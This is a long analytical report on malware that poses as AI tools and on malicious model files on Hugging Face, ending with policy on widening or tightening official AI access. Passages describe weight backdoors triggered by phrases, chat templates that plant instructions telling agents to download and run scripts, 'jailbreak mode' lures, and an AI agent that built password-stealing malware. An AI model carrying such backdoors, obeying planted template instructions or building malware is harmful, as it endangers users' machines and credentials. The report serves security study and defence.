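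Criminals were using AI brands as bait long before the gray market reached its present size. The Hacker News' *Fake AI Tools Used to Spread Malware* reports that in 2023 Meta removed more than 1,000 malicious links that used ChatGPT as a lure. ChatGPT already had a free version then.

### Cheap, free and "unlocked" versions

Some criminals do exploit users' wish to avoid restrictions, most often price. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, charges extra for the best models, one of which cost $0.30 per request in 2025. In *Backdooring the IDE*, Boychenko (2025) found three packages on npm, a site where developers share code, that advertised "the cheapest Cursor API". They sent the user's login details to the attacker and replaced part of the Mac version of Cursor with code from the attacker's server. One also switched off Cursor's automatic updates, which might otherwise have repaired the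 damage.

The packages had more than 3,200 downloads by the time Boychenko found them. Boychenko examined their code but did not report testing whether customers also got the cheap access. Customers who got it would have had little reason to suspect anything, and the attacker could have kept reading their source code for as long as they used the editor.

More recently, a GitHub page offered a free desktop version of Claude Opus 5. Help Net Security's *Fake Claude Opus 5 app delivers malware and wipes its own tracks* reports that the download contained an infostealer called RevStealer. The same people spread the malware through sites about game cheats, whose users are also accustomed to downloading unofficial programs.

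On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, and copies soon spread across GitHub. The security company Zscaler found a GitHub page advertising a working program built from the leaked code, with "unlocked" enterprise features and no message limits. The download contained the malware Vidar and GhostSocks. GhostSocks lets criminals route their internet traffic through the victim's computer. The page appeared near the top of Google's results for "leaked Claude Code".

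Samaa TV's *Downloading Claude Code leak you could get hacked* adds that the page promised free use and a "jailbreak mode". Neither promise made sense, because the leak did not include the model and Anthropic's servers still enforced the limits, as with any cracked client. A buyer who understood this would have recognized the fraud without inspecting the file.

Models that the public can't buy also make good lures. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos but let only a limited set of organizations use it, to find software vulnerabilities. BforeAI's *Anthropic Mythos Phishing Domains* (2026) counted 3,188 domains with names related to Claude or Mythos between April 1 and May 15. About 2,300 used only "Claude", 500 used only "Mythos" and 96 used both. Some of the sites invited companies to request early access or to submit details of their systems for a security scan. Others openly sold Claude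 accounts that had already passed an identity check.

BforeAI, which sells protection against this kind of impersonation, describes all 3,188 domains as built to exploit the two brands. That seems too strong, since the company also concedes that some of the security-themed domains could belong to genuine businesses, and many of the others were short-lived or not yet in use. Still, the roughly 600 names containing "Mythos" suggest that restricting access to a much-discussed model creates an opportunity for impostors. An unrestricted launch would also have attracted them, as DeepSeek's did, but visitors could have compared the fakes with an official product.

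Criminals can also use restrictions to trick people who use only the official product. From April 20 to 22, 2026, criminals emailed people at more than 2,000 organizations, claiming that their Claude accounts had violated the usage policy. An attached "appeal form" led through two fake Claude pages to what Microsoft believes was a fake Microsoft login page. The economic argument concerns users who go elsewhere, so it doesn't cover this danger. But criminals can use pretexts other than usage rules. In another campaign, they sent as many as 100,000 emails in one day telling ChatGPT subscribers to update their payment details.

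### Programs that never refuse

OpenAIUncensored.exe is the most direct example of a lure aimed at people who want a chatbot that won't refuse their requests. SonicWall's *Fake ChatGPT delivers Real Cryptominer* explains that the program opened a window titled "OPEN AI Uncensored", which displayed the official ChatGPT website. Because this was the ordinary chatbot, it would have refused the same requests as before. The program also installed software that used the victim's computer to mine cryptocurrency, and set Windows' built-in antivirus program to skip the folder.

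Only two antivirus engines on VirusTotal flagged the file when SonicWall analyzed it, so even someone who checked it carefully could have received almost no warning. Users of cracked software may also dismiss correct warnings.

In 2024, FIN7, a criminal group with ties to Russia, ran at least seven websites advertising an AI generator of fake nude images. Silent Push's *FIN7 hosting honeypot domains with malicious AI Generators* found that visitors who accepted a free download, or uploaded a photo for a free trial, got infostealers. Mainstream image generators usually refuse to make such images, so behavior restrictions may well have helped FIN7 find victims. Few people would want to lift this restriction, though, because the images often show someone who has not consented. The same malware campaign also used fake copies of Zoom and a cheat for the video game Fortnite.

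Attackers also use the names of criminal chatbots to spread malware. Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* describes malware on GitHub disguised as WormGPT and KawaiiGPT, and Microsoft found the program from the fake DeepSeek installer under the name FraudGPT. People looking for these products will find it hard to spot a fake, because many unrelated sellers have used the name WormGPT and Cisco Talos concluded that FraudGPT did not exist.

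### How many lures promise an unrestricted model

Trend Micro's investigation is better evidence of which kind of lure is most common than a list of memorable cases, because it covered a range of lures from what was probably a single operation. Trend Micro found 38 archives containing the same malware, under more than 25 brand names, and named 22 of them.

| What the archive's name suggests | Number | Examples |
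|---|---|---|
| An unrestricted chatbot | 2 | WormGPT, KawaiiGPT |
| Another AI assistant, agent or coding tool | 10 | Claude Code, OpenClaw |
| A video, image or voice tool | 5 | Seedance, Voicemod |
| A finance or trading tool | 2 | A free Bloomberg terminal |
| Another utility | 3 | A YouTube downloader |

By this count, 9% of the lures offered an unrestricted chatbot. The share was higher among the GitHub pages the operation used to distribute the malware before the Claude Code leak, where two of the six known pages offered WormGPT or KawaiiGPT. Both samples are small, but unrestricted chatbots were a minority in each.

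Price and usage limits were probably more important than the archive names suggest. According to Trend Micro, the operation's pages offered free access, leaked features or cracked versions, and an archive called "Claude Code" could have been advertised with any of these offers.

The Russian security company Kaspersky (2026) reports much larger numbers but sorts them only by brand. It detected more than 92,000 attacks disguised as AI services between January and early May. ChatGPT accounted for 49%, and Claude and Gemini for 18% each. A fake ChatGPT installer and a fake crack for its paid version would presumably both count as ChatGPT, so the figures don't show how many people wanted the ordinary product and how many wanted to get around a restriction.

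Criminals seem to choose which software to imitate mainly by how many people will be looking for it. Among attacks on small and medium-sized businesses from January to April 2026, Kaspersky (2026) detected 33,300 disguised as AI tools and almost 415,000 disguised as messaging and video-call programs. In the same months of 2025, Zoom was the most common disguise among the malicious and unwanted files that Kaspersky found at such businesses. Zoom has no refusals to remove, and anyone can join a call for free, so demand for an unrestricted or cracked version probably doesn't explain its use as a disguise.

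Behavior restrictions therefore explain little of the malware in these reports. Access restrictions explain somewhat more, because offers of free, cheap or unreleased products are fairly common, but most of the lures would still have worked even if every AI company had dropped its limits. The operators also switch easily between the products they imitate. Kaspersky's *What happens if you download a cracked program?* describes criminals spreading the same malware through fake DeepSeek and Grok applications and through supposed cracks for design programs such as AutoCAD.

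Looking for an unrestricted model can still be risky even if only a small share of malware uses one as a lure. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a million people download an application with a famous AI brand and 1% of them get malware, while 10,000 look for an uncensored application and 10% of them get malware. Uncensored applications would then account for 1,000 of the 11,000 malicious downloads, or 9%, the same share as in Trend Micro's list. But the people who looked for them would have faced ten times the risk of those who downloaded the branded application.

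The economic argument depends on that second comparison, and incident reports don't provide it. They are better evidence of how much of the total harm from fake AI software comes from unrestricted applications. That share could be small even if these applications are much more dangerous, because far more people want ChatGPT.

### What the numbers leave out

Security companies publish impressive numbers, but they count very different things.

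| Case | Published number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Fake video generators | 2.3 million | Total reach of a sample of ads in the EU |
| A Facebook post about a fake AI tool | 62,000 | Views |
| "Awesome AI Windows plugin" | 66,000 | Devices targeted in one run |
| Cheap Cursor packages | 3,200 | Downloads |
| Claude and Mythos impersonation | 3,188 | Registered domain names |
| Malware disguised as AI services | 92,000 | Attacks that Kaspersky's products detected |

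None of these figures is a count of infected people. Microsoft says that campaigns like the one with the fictitious plugin infect tens to hundreds of thousands of computers, but its precise figure is for devices targeted. Kaspersky's figure, like Avast's for fake cracks, covers only the company's own customers and presumably includes many attacks that its products blocked.

Attackers can also manipulate download counts. One malicious repository on Hugging Face showed about 244,000 downloads in less than 18 hours, and HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) concluded that the count was almost certainly inflated to make it look popular.

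Kaspersky's *Malware attacks on SMBs disguised as AI services surged by five times* (2026) compares the first four months of 2026 with the same period of 2025. But Kaspersky's 2025 study of small businesses covered only two AI products, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, while the 2026 study also covered Claude and OpenClaw, an AI agent. If the 2025 baseline came from the shorter list, part of the increase is due to searching for more names. Some of it is probably real, since Claude and OpenClaw had become much more popular.

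Several reports may also describe the same criminals, so counting reports could overstate the number of separate operations. Microsoft says Trend Micro and Zscaler were looking at the same broad network of fake tools that it had found. Mandiant, Morphisec and Check Point each saw signs of a Vietnamese connection in the fake video generators, although this doesn't establish that one group ran them all.

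The number of articles on AI-themed malware is also a poor measure of how common such malware is, because security companies have a commercial incentive to write about what attracts readers, and an article about a fake Claude attracts more readers than one about another fake invoice.

Most of these reports lack a denominator, meaning the number of people who looked for a product or the number of places where they could have found it. Trend Micro came closest to providing one. It found 104 GitHub repositories with keywords related to the Claude Code leak, all created within a week of it, and confirmed that three of them (about 3%) distributed malware. The other 101 were not necessarily harmless.

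A person searching for the leaked code could still have faced a much higher risk than 3%, because a malicious repository was near the top of Google's results. Researchers could test whether unrestricted AI is more dangerous than ordinary AI by searching for both as users do, downloading the first results and comparing how often they contain malware.

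## Scans of model files for hidden code and backdoors

A model file consists mostly of numbers, but it can harm the person who downloads it in two ways. The file, or a script that comes with it, may run an attacker's code. Or someone may have trained the model to behave normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then do something harmful.

### How a downloaded model can run code

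Most of the danger from hidden code comes from pickle, a common way of saving data in the programming language Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and a program follows them when it loads the file. Some of these instructions import a function and run it. Developers need them to rebuild complicated models, but an attacker can use them to run commands as soon as somebody loads the file.

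*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) sorted 15 model formats by whether an attacker could put code in them. Pickle and its variants were vulnerable, and several formats used by the Keras and TensorFlow software were partly vulnerable. The other six had no known weakness of this kind. They include Safetensors, which Hugging Face developed as a safer way to store models, and GGUF, the usual format for models that people run at home.

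A safe format protects only against code in the model file itself. In May 2026, HiddenLayer found a repository whose description was copied almost word for word from an OpenAI model's, but with instructions to run a script. The script displayed fake training results, then installed an infostealer. A model's settings file can also point to Python scripts in the same repository, which run if the user has agreed to trust them.

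Attackers can also use the chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. Düzgün explains that the usual software for GGUF models keeps templates from running commands on the computer. But a template can still add hidden instructions to the conversation. GGUF files include the template, while Safetensors models usually have it in a separate file.

| Danger | Pickle | GGUF | Safetensors |
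|---|---|---|---|
| Code that runs when the file loads | Yes | None known | None known |
| Hidden instructions in the chat template | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful scripts alongside the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weights trained to respond to a trigger | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No file format can rule out a backdoor in a model's weights, because a format controls only what kind of data the file holds, and backdoored weights are valid numbers like those of any other model.

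### What scans of the whole hub found

Hugging Face runs its own scanner on uploads and, according to its *Hub documentation*, also has the security company Protect AI scan public repositories. *4M Models Scanned* reports that by April 2025 Protect AI had found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. An issue isn't necessarily an attack, because some scanners flag any function that could run code.

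Zhao and colleagues looked further into such alerts and found no malicious use of one Python function that their filter had flagged 3,775 times in models. After more analysis and a manual review, they counted 91 malicious models, 76 of them in pickle formats. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a higher count of 400 models with malicious code, made by JFrog, another security company.

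| Scan | Models or repositories covered | Number found | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, early 2024 | Over 400,000 | 3,354 (0.8%) | Models using functions that could run code |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | 705,991 | 91 (0.013%) | Models with malicious code, including some researchers' demonstrations |
| JFrog, cited by Trend Micro | Over 1 million | 400 (under 0.04%) | Models with malicious code |
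| Protect AI, April 2025 | 1.41 million | 51,700 (3.7%) | Models with an unsafe or suspicious issue |
| Düzgün, November 2026 | 3,273,389 | 5 (0.00015%) | Malicious GGUF models |

The highest rate is more than 20,000 times the lowest, mainly because the scans counted different things. Düzgün's figure of five covers only GGUF files and excludes anything Hugging Face had already removed, so it is not a count of every malicious model on the hub.

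*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on false alarms. The researchers examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found 9,544 pickle-based models in 929 of them (9.3%). Hugging Face had labeled 21 of these models "unsafe" and had no valid scan result for another 685. The researchers inspected all 706 by hand and found nothing malicious. PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face uses for pickle files, had wrongly flagged 177 of the 706, or about 25%.

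The researchers did not inspect the 8,838 models that Hugging Face had labeled "safe" or "caution", so their findings don't show that all popular models are clean. Attackers may also reach people through repositories too new or obscure to count as popular.

Qin and colleagues built a scanner that caught all 92 malicious models in a test set and wrongly flagged only 0.7% of the harmless ones. Even a scanner this accurate would produce mostly false alarms on a real hub. Zhao and colleagues' collection contained roughly 360,000 pickle-based models, 76 of them malicious. At that rate, the scanner would wrongly flag about 2,500 of the harmless models, so only about 3% of its warnings would be correct. People who download models could learn to ignore warnings, as users of cracked software do.

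A restricted loader avoids this problem by running only functions on an approved list, but it also blocks some harmless models. *PickleBall* (2025) found that 219 of 1,426 repositories with pickle-based models (15%) contained a model that a standard restricted loader would reject. Some users therefore have a practical reason to turn the protection off.

Pickle is also still heavily used. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites research showing that monthly downloads from repositories with pickle-based models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025.

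### Attacks and researchers' demonstrations

Security researchers upload some malicious-looking models to test a hub's defenses. In early 2024, JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reported about 100 models with "real, harmful payloads". But it also attributes most "malicious" payloads to researchers and to bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards for reporting security flaws. It is unclear, then, how many of these models were real attacks.

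JFrog's main example was a model uploaded by an account called baller423. Loading it let someone at a particular internet address run commands on the user's computer. The address belonged to a South Korean research network, and a similar model from another account carried a warning not to download it. JFrog connected a decoy computer with fake secrets to the attacker's server, but received no commands before the connection ended a day later. The uploaders may well have been researchers, but a working payload could still have endangered anyone who loaded the model.

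In January 2025, ReversingLabs, another security company, reported two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanner had missed. The files were damaged in a way that confused the scanner, but the malicious code still ran. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like tests of a new method than an attempt to fool users. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours and improved its scanner.

Several cases from 2026 were clearly attacks. The fake OpenAI repository installed malware that stole passwords and cryptocurrency keys, and 657 of the 667 accounts that "liked" it had names that looked automatically generated. HiddenLayer found nearly the same script in six other repositories, including one named after DeepSeek's V4 model. In October, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) described many fakes on Hugging Face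 that mined cryptocurrency for the attackers, including one of the most popular, which contained no model.

*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) classes another fake Qwen2 model as malicious because it gave an outside server control of the user's computer. The model was downloaded 108 times in three days, and Hugging Face's scanners had either found no problem or not finished. But the account's name contained the words "Testing Space", so the model could have been an experiment.

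In November, JFrog traced a fake Llama model to an AI agent. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the agent's password-stealing program ran on the agent's own machine 14 seconds after the upload and published the agent's credentials. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no other victims.

The five models in Düzgün's scan contained two kinds of attack. In two, the attacker had hidden a program at the end of the file, in a section that loading software never reads. The attacker first uploaded these models with harmless templates, then changed the templates on November 26 so that the models would begin every answer with a command. A user who copied and ran the command would install the hidden program, which could steal passwords and record keystrokes. The other three targeted AI agents with permission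 to run commands. If a user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a fake instruction to download and run a script.

ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) notes that merely loading these files does no harm. The figure of more than 2,400 victims in Düzgün's headline is the number of downloads. People who downloaded the first two models before November 26 received the hidden program without the template that would have prompted them to run it. The number of infections could therefore be much smaller.

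Hugging Face had disabled all five models by November 29. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found that a copy of one was still available on Ollama, another model hub, where it had 173 downloads.

Criminals also use Hugging Face to advertise malware. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reports that attackers used 3,501 of its Spaces, pages meant for demonstrating AI applications, to promote fake game cheats. That is far more than the number of malicious models in any of the 2026 cases, and the attackers' targets weren't looking for an AI model.

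### Backdoors in the weights

A backdoor in the weights contains no code for a scanner to find. Trend Micro describes how such a backdoor can stay inactive until a trigger makes the model leak data or take an unauthorized action. For example, a coding model might write secure programs but add a security flaw when a request contains a certain phrase.

Random testing is unlikely to find a backdoor's trigger. If the trigger is three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possible phrases. A tester who tried a million of them would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding it.

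A buyer can easily check whether a supposed copy of an official model is genuine by comparing it with the original, since the two files should be identical. This check doesn't work for an uncensored model, which is supposed to differ from the original. The comparison will show that the weights have changed, but not whether the changes did anything besides remove refusals.

Compression makes the problem worse because a model can appear harmless at full precision but misbehave after conversion to GGUF. Researchers produced such versions of three popular models in the laboratory. An honest person could convert one and publish the harmful result without knowing it.

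A poisoned chat template can have a similar effect without changing the weights. Düzgün cites a 2026 study by Fogel and colleagues, who tested such templates on 18 models and four programs for running the models. Their tests included triggers that stayed dormant until a certain phrase appeared. But these attacks are easier to detect than altered weights because the template is readable text.

The scans of Hugging Face looked for harmful code, hidden files and poisoned templates, so the low infection rates they found don't apply to backdoors in the weights. But none of the attacks described above used a weight backdoor. A thief who wants passwords can get them more easily with a script than by training a backdoor into a model, so weight backdoors may appeal more to attackers with a particular target.

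### Are uncensored models infected more often?

No published study appears to have compared infection rates in uncensored and ordinary models. Düzgün's scan comes closest. All five malicious models it found had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names, even though such models are a small part of the hub.

In July, Stokel-Walker counted more than 6,500 models labeled uncensored. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Düzgün's scan included 226,310 GGUF repositories. Even if all 6,500 labeled models were in GGUF format, they would be only about 3% of the repositories scanned. On these rough figures, about one in 1,300 uncensored models was malicious, compared with none of the roughly 220,000 other GGUF repositories.

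But the five models came from only two accounts, and three of them were identical. Two attackers choosing labels at random would be unlikely to both pick one that fits only 3% of repositories, so uncensored models probably do attract some attackers, but two attackers are too few to estimate how much more dangerous these models are. One of the two had also created 12 empty repositories named after expected model releases, which suggests plans for other lures. Attackers in other 2026 cases mostly imitated ordinary models, and only one of the seven repositories that HiddenLayer linked together had "uncensored" in its name.

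Uncensored models may be less likely than the average model to run hidden code when loaded. About three quarters of those in Lin and colleagues' 2025 count were compressed copies, many of them presumably in GGUF format, which would not run hidden code. Most of the malicious models that Zhao and colleagues found used pickle, a format that can run code when a file is loaded.

The five models also seem to pose little overall risk. ThreatDown had counted 22 million downloads of uncensored models in 30 days. If the total was similar in November, the malicious models accounted for about one download in 9,000. Model files look safer than free relays, since at least 4% of the relays that Liu and colleagues tested behaved maliciously. That comparison leaves out backdoors in the weights, which nobody has counted.

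A proper study would match each uncensored model with an ordinary modification of the same original, in the same format and with a similar upload date, number of downloads and account history. Researchers would run the same scanner on both groups' files, including templates and accompanying scripts. People who did not know which group a model belonged to would check each alert by hand. The study would need to collect new uploads every day, because a single scan misses models the hub has already removed. It should count both attackers and files, so that one busy account could not determine the result.

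Even this study might miss a moderate difference. Suppose one ordinary model in 10,000 is malicious, which is close to the rate Zhao and colleagues found. Researchers would need about 235,000 models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled rate among uncensored models. That is far more uncensored models than anyone has counted on the hub. If they scanned 8,000 uncensored models and a very large number of ordinary ones, they could reliably detect only a difference of about fivefold or more.

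## Policies that change official access

AI companies have little control over what unofficial sellers put in their products, but they can affect demand for those products by changing official access. They can tighten access by strengthening filters or shutting out more people, or widen it by refusing less, opening new markets or cutting prices. Tightening access may prevent some misuse but send harmless users to dangerous sellers, while widening it may draw those users back but allow more misuse.

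### The arguments for tightening and widening

When a chatbot refuses a request, many people probably give up or ask a rival chatbot, so a stricter filter may push few of them to the gray market. Complaints on crime forums about short-lived jailbreaks suggest that stricter filters can also make misuse slower and more expensive without stopping it completely.

Restrictions can be very effective against people who simply ask. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* describes an internal OpenAI test in which the standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of a set of advanced cybersecurity requests, while a version for approved users completed 95%. OpenAI presumably chose requests that its safeguards are meant to stop, so the 1.5% is a poor guide to how the standard model handles everyday security questions, and may be a poor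 guide to how it handles jailbreak attempts.

The possible harm also grows as models improve. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), lists cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the serious risks of misuse. A restriction that removes even a small chance of disaster may be worth a lot of inconvenience.

One argument for widening official access is that a company can investigate suspicious customers of its own chatbot, but not people who run an open-weight model at home. If a refusal drives a dangerous user to such a model, the company may lose its best chance of noticing them.

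Another argument against tighter restrictions is that they take tools from defenders while attackers keep theirs. OpenAI accepted part of this in February 2026, when it started a program for security professionals. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from the code's owner or from an attacker. It concedes that restrictions had "historically created friction for good-faith work". It also predicts that many models with strong hacking skills, some of them open-weight, will soon be widely available. GLM-5.3, which has weak safeguards, came out six months later.

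### What happened when NBC left iTunes

The case for widening official access is stronger if many of the people denied it go to unofficial suppliers. Researchers have measured this kind of switching for television. In 2007, the American network NBC disagreed with Apple over prices, and on December 1 its shows disappeared from the iTunes store. Viewers could still buy them on DVD or pirate them.

In *Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers*, Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues (2010) compared daily downloads on Mininova in the two weeks before and the two weeks after NBC left iTunes. Mininova was then the most popular site for finding pirated files on BitTorrent. Because piracy might have changed in December anyway, they used shows from ABC, CBS and Fox, which stayed on iTunes, as a control group. This method, called difference-in-differences, attributes to the withdrawal only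 the change in NBC piracy beyond the change for the other networks.

| Period | Change in NBC piracy relative to other networks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| NBC leaves iTunes, December 2007 | +11.4% | +3.4% to +19.4% |
| Same weeks of 2008, when nothing changed on iTunes | −5.5% | −17% to +6% |
| NBC returns to iTunes, September 2008 | −7.7% | −27% to +11% |

(The last two intervals are calculated from the study's standard errors.)

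This is good evidence that the withdrawal increased piracy. The two groups of shows had followed similar trends until the end of November, and NBC's shows had no comparable rise a year later. The supply of pirated episodes also grew. In the two weeks after the withdrawal, 147 NBC episodes appeared on Mininova for the first time, including whole seasons of *Xena: Warrior Princess*, compared with none from the other networks.

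Danaher and colleagues estimate that people pirated 48,000 more NBC episodes a day, about twice the 23,000 a day that iTunes had been selling. (Their figures of 27 extra downloads for each of 1,683 episodes give about 45,000.) They suggest that starting to pirate takes a one-time effort, such as learning to use BitTorrent or getting over moral qualms. After that, people can download as much as they like for free.

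The comparison with iTunes sales is much weaker than the 11.4% estimate. The margin of error is so wide that the extra piracy could have been smaller than the lost sales. The researchers also counted a file containing several episodes as one download for each episode. If all the extra piracy had come from files that each contained a 20-episode season, 45,000 downloads a day would be only about 2,250 files. The study therefore can't establish what share of iTunes customers became pirates.

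If learning to pirate does take a one-time effort, restoring legal supply may not bring everyone back. The estimated drop in piracy after NBC's return was smaller than the earlier rise, which fits this idea. But the return coincided with a new television season, and the interval around the estimate is wide enough to include both a full reversal and no drop.

There is also some evidence that new legal supply can reduce piracy. Members of the same research group later found that piracy of ABC's shows fell after the network added them to Hulu, then a free streaming site.

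### How far the television evidence applies to AI

A pirated episode is nearly the same product as the one on iTunes. The closest AI equivalent is an honest relay, which supplies the real Claude to someone who can't buy it officially. The NBC result is therefore more relevant to access restrictions than to refusals. Users who want an uncensored model after a refusal usually have to accept a weaker one, particularly if they run it on their own computer.

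AI users also have better official alternatives than NBC's viewers did. NBC's withdrawal had no detectable effect on its DVD sales rankings at Amazon, so people who lost the downloads apparently didn't consider box sets a good substitute. ChatGPT is usually a much closer substitute for Claude than box sets were for downloads.

Copy protection is a better parallel for behavior restrictions, because customers get the product but can't do everything they want with it. Danaher and colleagues cite two papers arguing that copy protection may increase piracy by making legal files less useful than pirated ones. They don't give the size of the effect, so it is hard to say how much a refusal might matter by comparison.

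The study also covered only a few weeks and only older shows. It left out NBC's new season, which Apple had refused to sell from September, so the result is better evidence about taking away a product people already use than about holding back a new one.

### Verified access for security professionals

OpenAI and Anthropic now try to widen access for defenders without widening it for everyone. OpenAI says it aims to make defensive tools as widely available as possible while preventing misuse. In April, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding its program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. People who passed an identity check would face fewer blocks on security work. Only vetted security companies, organizations and researchers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model.

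OpenAI has kept this stepped approach. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that in August the company divided its Daybreak program into a Blue tier for finding and fixing vulnerabilities and a Red tier with more advanced models for testing defenses by attacking them. CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the newest model first to a limited number of Red customers in November, with extra identity and account-security requirements.

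These programs still leave out many honest people. A self-taught researcher with no employer can't get Anthropic's permission to develop exploits, and some people don't want to show an ID. Those left out may also miss out on a more capable model, because OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber outperforms its general model Astra on most security tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse.

Price can exclude defenders too. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, published in September, promises $1 billion for subsidized access, training and support for people who protect essential services. That could help a small hospital or water company, but probably not a hobbyist looking for bugs at home.

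Verified access usually means more monitoring. OpenAI warns that it may limit access to permissive models for customers who don't let it keep their data. In the fall, it told Blue members that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had chosen not to share it. Some members feared that they would be training a competitor. OpenAI's safety lead, Fouad Matin, told CyberScoop that members could still opt out of training and that the company wanted the data to prevent abuse.

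That explanation may satisfy many customers, but people who handle a client's secrets have a good reason to avoid any outside service. They could run an ordinary open-weight model on their own servers, as Hugging Face's team did in July.

In published results from its security models, OpenAI says GPT-6 found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and developed exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The owners received reports of all of them and fixed them. These results show how much defenders can gain from a capable model, but not whether verified access keeps people out of the gray market. OpenAI's April announcement gives the number of people it approves, but not how many it turns away or what they do next.

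The companies could measure fairly easily whether approving applicants reduces unofficial use. Anthropic, for example, has a backlog of applications, so some suitable applicants have access while others are waiting. It could approve suitable applicants in random order and survey both groups about the other tools they use. The survey would have to be anonymous, because applicants might not otherwise admit to using a relay.

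Verified accounts are an obvious target for thieves and resellers. If the 95% and 1.5% figures are roughly right for the requests a criminal would make, a verified account is worth far more to a criminal than an ordinary one. OpenAI's extra account-security requirements should make theft harder, but a customer could still pass every check and then rent out the account. OpenAI seems aware of this kind of risk, since it may also limit access through outside platforms, where it knows less about who is using the model.

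### Identity checks and region blocks

Identity checks for ordinary users have already created a trade, described by BforeAI and Qian, in verified accounts and in people recruited to pass the checks. The checks can still be useful, because recruiting somebody costs money, and an account that is expensive to replace gives its owner a reason not to get banned. But they may also have made the gray market more harmful by putting the people recruited at risk of identity fraud.

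The checks also burden people who have done nothing wrong. Someone without a valid passport or driver's license may be unable to pass, and others may not trust an AI company with a copy of their ID. If AI companies published how many users fail or abandon the checks, it would help outsiders judge how many people are excluded.

Region blocks mainly target governments and companies, but they also exclude everyone else in the region. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei defended Anthropic's safety record by citing its refusal to serve Chinese-controlled firms. Professors and students in Shanghai can't buy Claude either, and such people are among the relays' customers.

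These customers are probably the clearest case of displacement in the gray market, because they want the same product that Anthropic sells elsewhere. They could lawfully use a Chinese model instead, the best of which are not far behind Anthropic's. Some still pay for a relay, which suggests that a good lawful substitute doesn't satisfy everyone.

The value of the block depends on how well it stops the companies and governments it targets. If large Chinese companies find a way around the ownership rule, the block will mostly inconvenience individuals. If the rule works, Anthropic may reasonably accept the relay trade as a side effect, though the relays' customers bear most of the harm.

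### Adult content behind an age check

Sexual content is a better candidate for wider official access than hacking, because demand for it is mostly lawful and, judging from the uncensored models on Hugging Face, large. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT for age-verified adults. OpenAI later postponed it.

Such a policy is meant to give adults more freedom while keeping children out. It would still exclude adults who fail or refuse the age check, and anyone who wants material the company continues to ban, such as sexual images of real people.

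An age check may also deter the adults it is meant to admit. Many people don't want their name attached to their sexual fantasies, and an anonymous website may seem safer, though the leak at My Lovely AI showed that it might not be. A company could deter fewer of them by using an outside service that confirms a customer's age without passing on the name.

As with identity checks, people could sell verified accounts, but children might not need to buy one if they can borrow a parent's. An adult mode could also cause harms unrelated to the gray market, such as users becoming dependent on a chatbot, so it might not be a good idea overall even if it drew customers away from risky sites.

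### Anthropic's pause on new releases

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the explanation that the company's misuse classifiers, or filters, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The pause has a condition for ending but no fixed date. Anthropic has separately delayed training its next model, as ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports.

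The pause keeps the public from using new models, but customers can still use the ones already on sale. It should displace fewer people than a withdrawal would, since nobody loses a tool they rely on. Impatient customers can also go to OpenAI or Google. Anthropic gives up sales by waiting, which makes its stated reason more credible.

Amodei hopes that rivals will copy Anthropic's safety practices in what he calls a "Race to the Top" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). But if every major company paused releases, impatient customers would have no newer official product. Open-weight developers that kept working at their current pace would catch up with the best public models in about three months. They might take longer if they had been learning from the closed companies' new models.

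When a company holds back a model, impostors can also exploit the wait, as they did in an earlier case involving Anthropic's Mythos. According to Constantin, Amodei said that Anthropic held back the model for four months. South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reports that Anthropic released a version with safeguards in June. While access was limited, impostors offered fake early access. A pause could give them a similar opening, especially if the company has already described the model in public, but it doesn't create verified accounts to resell.

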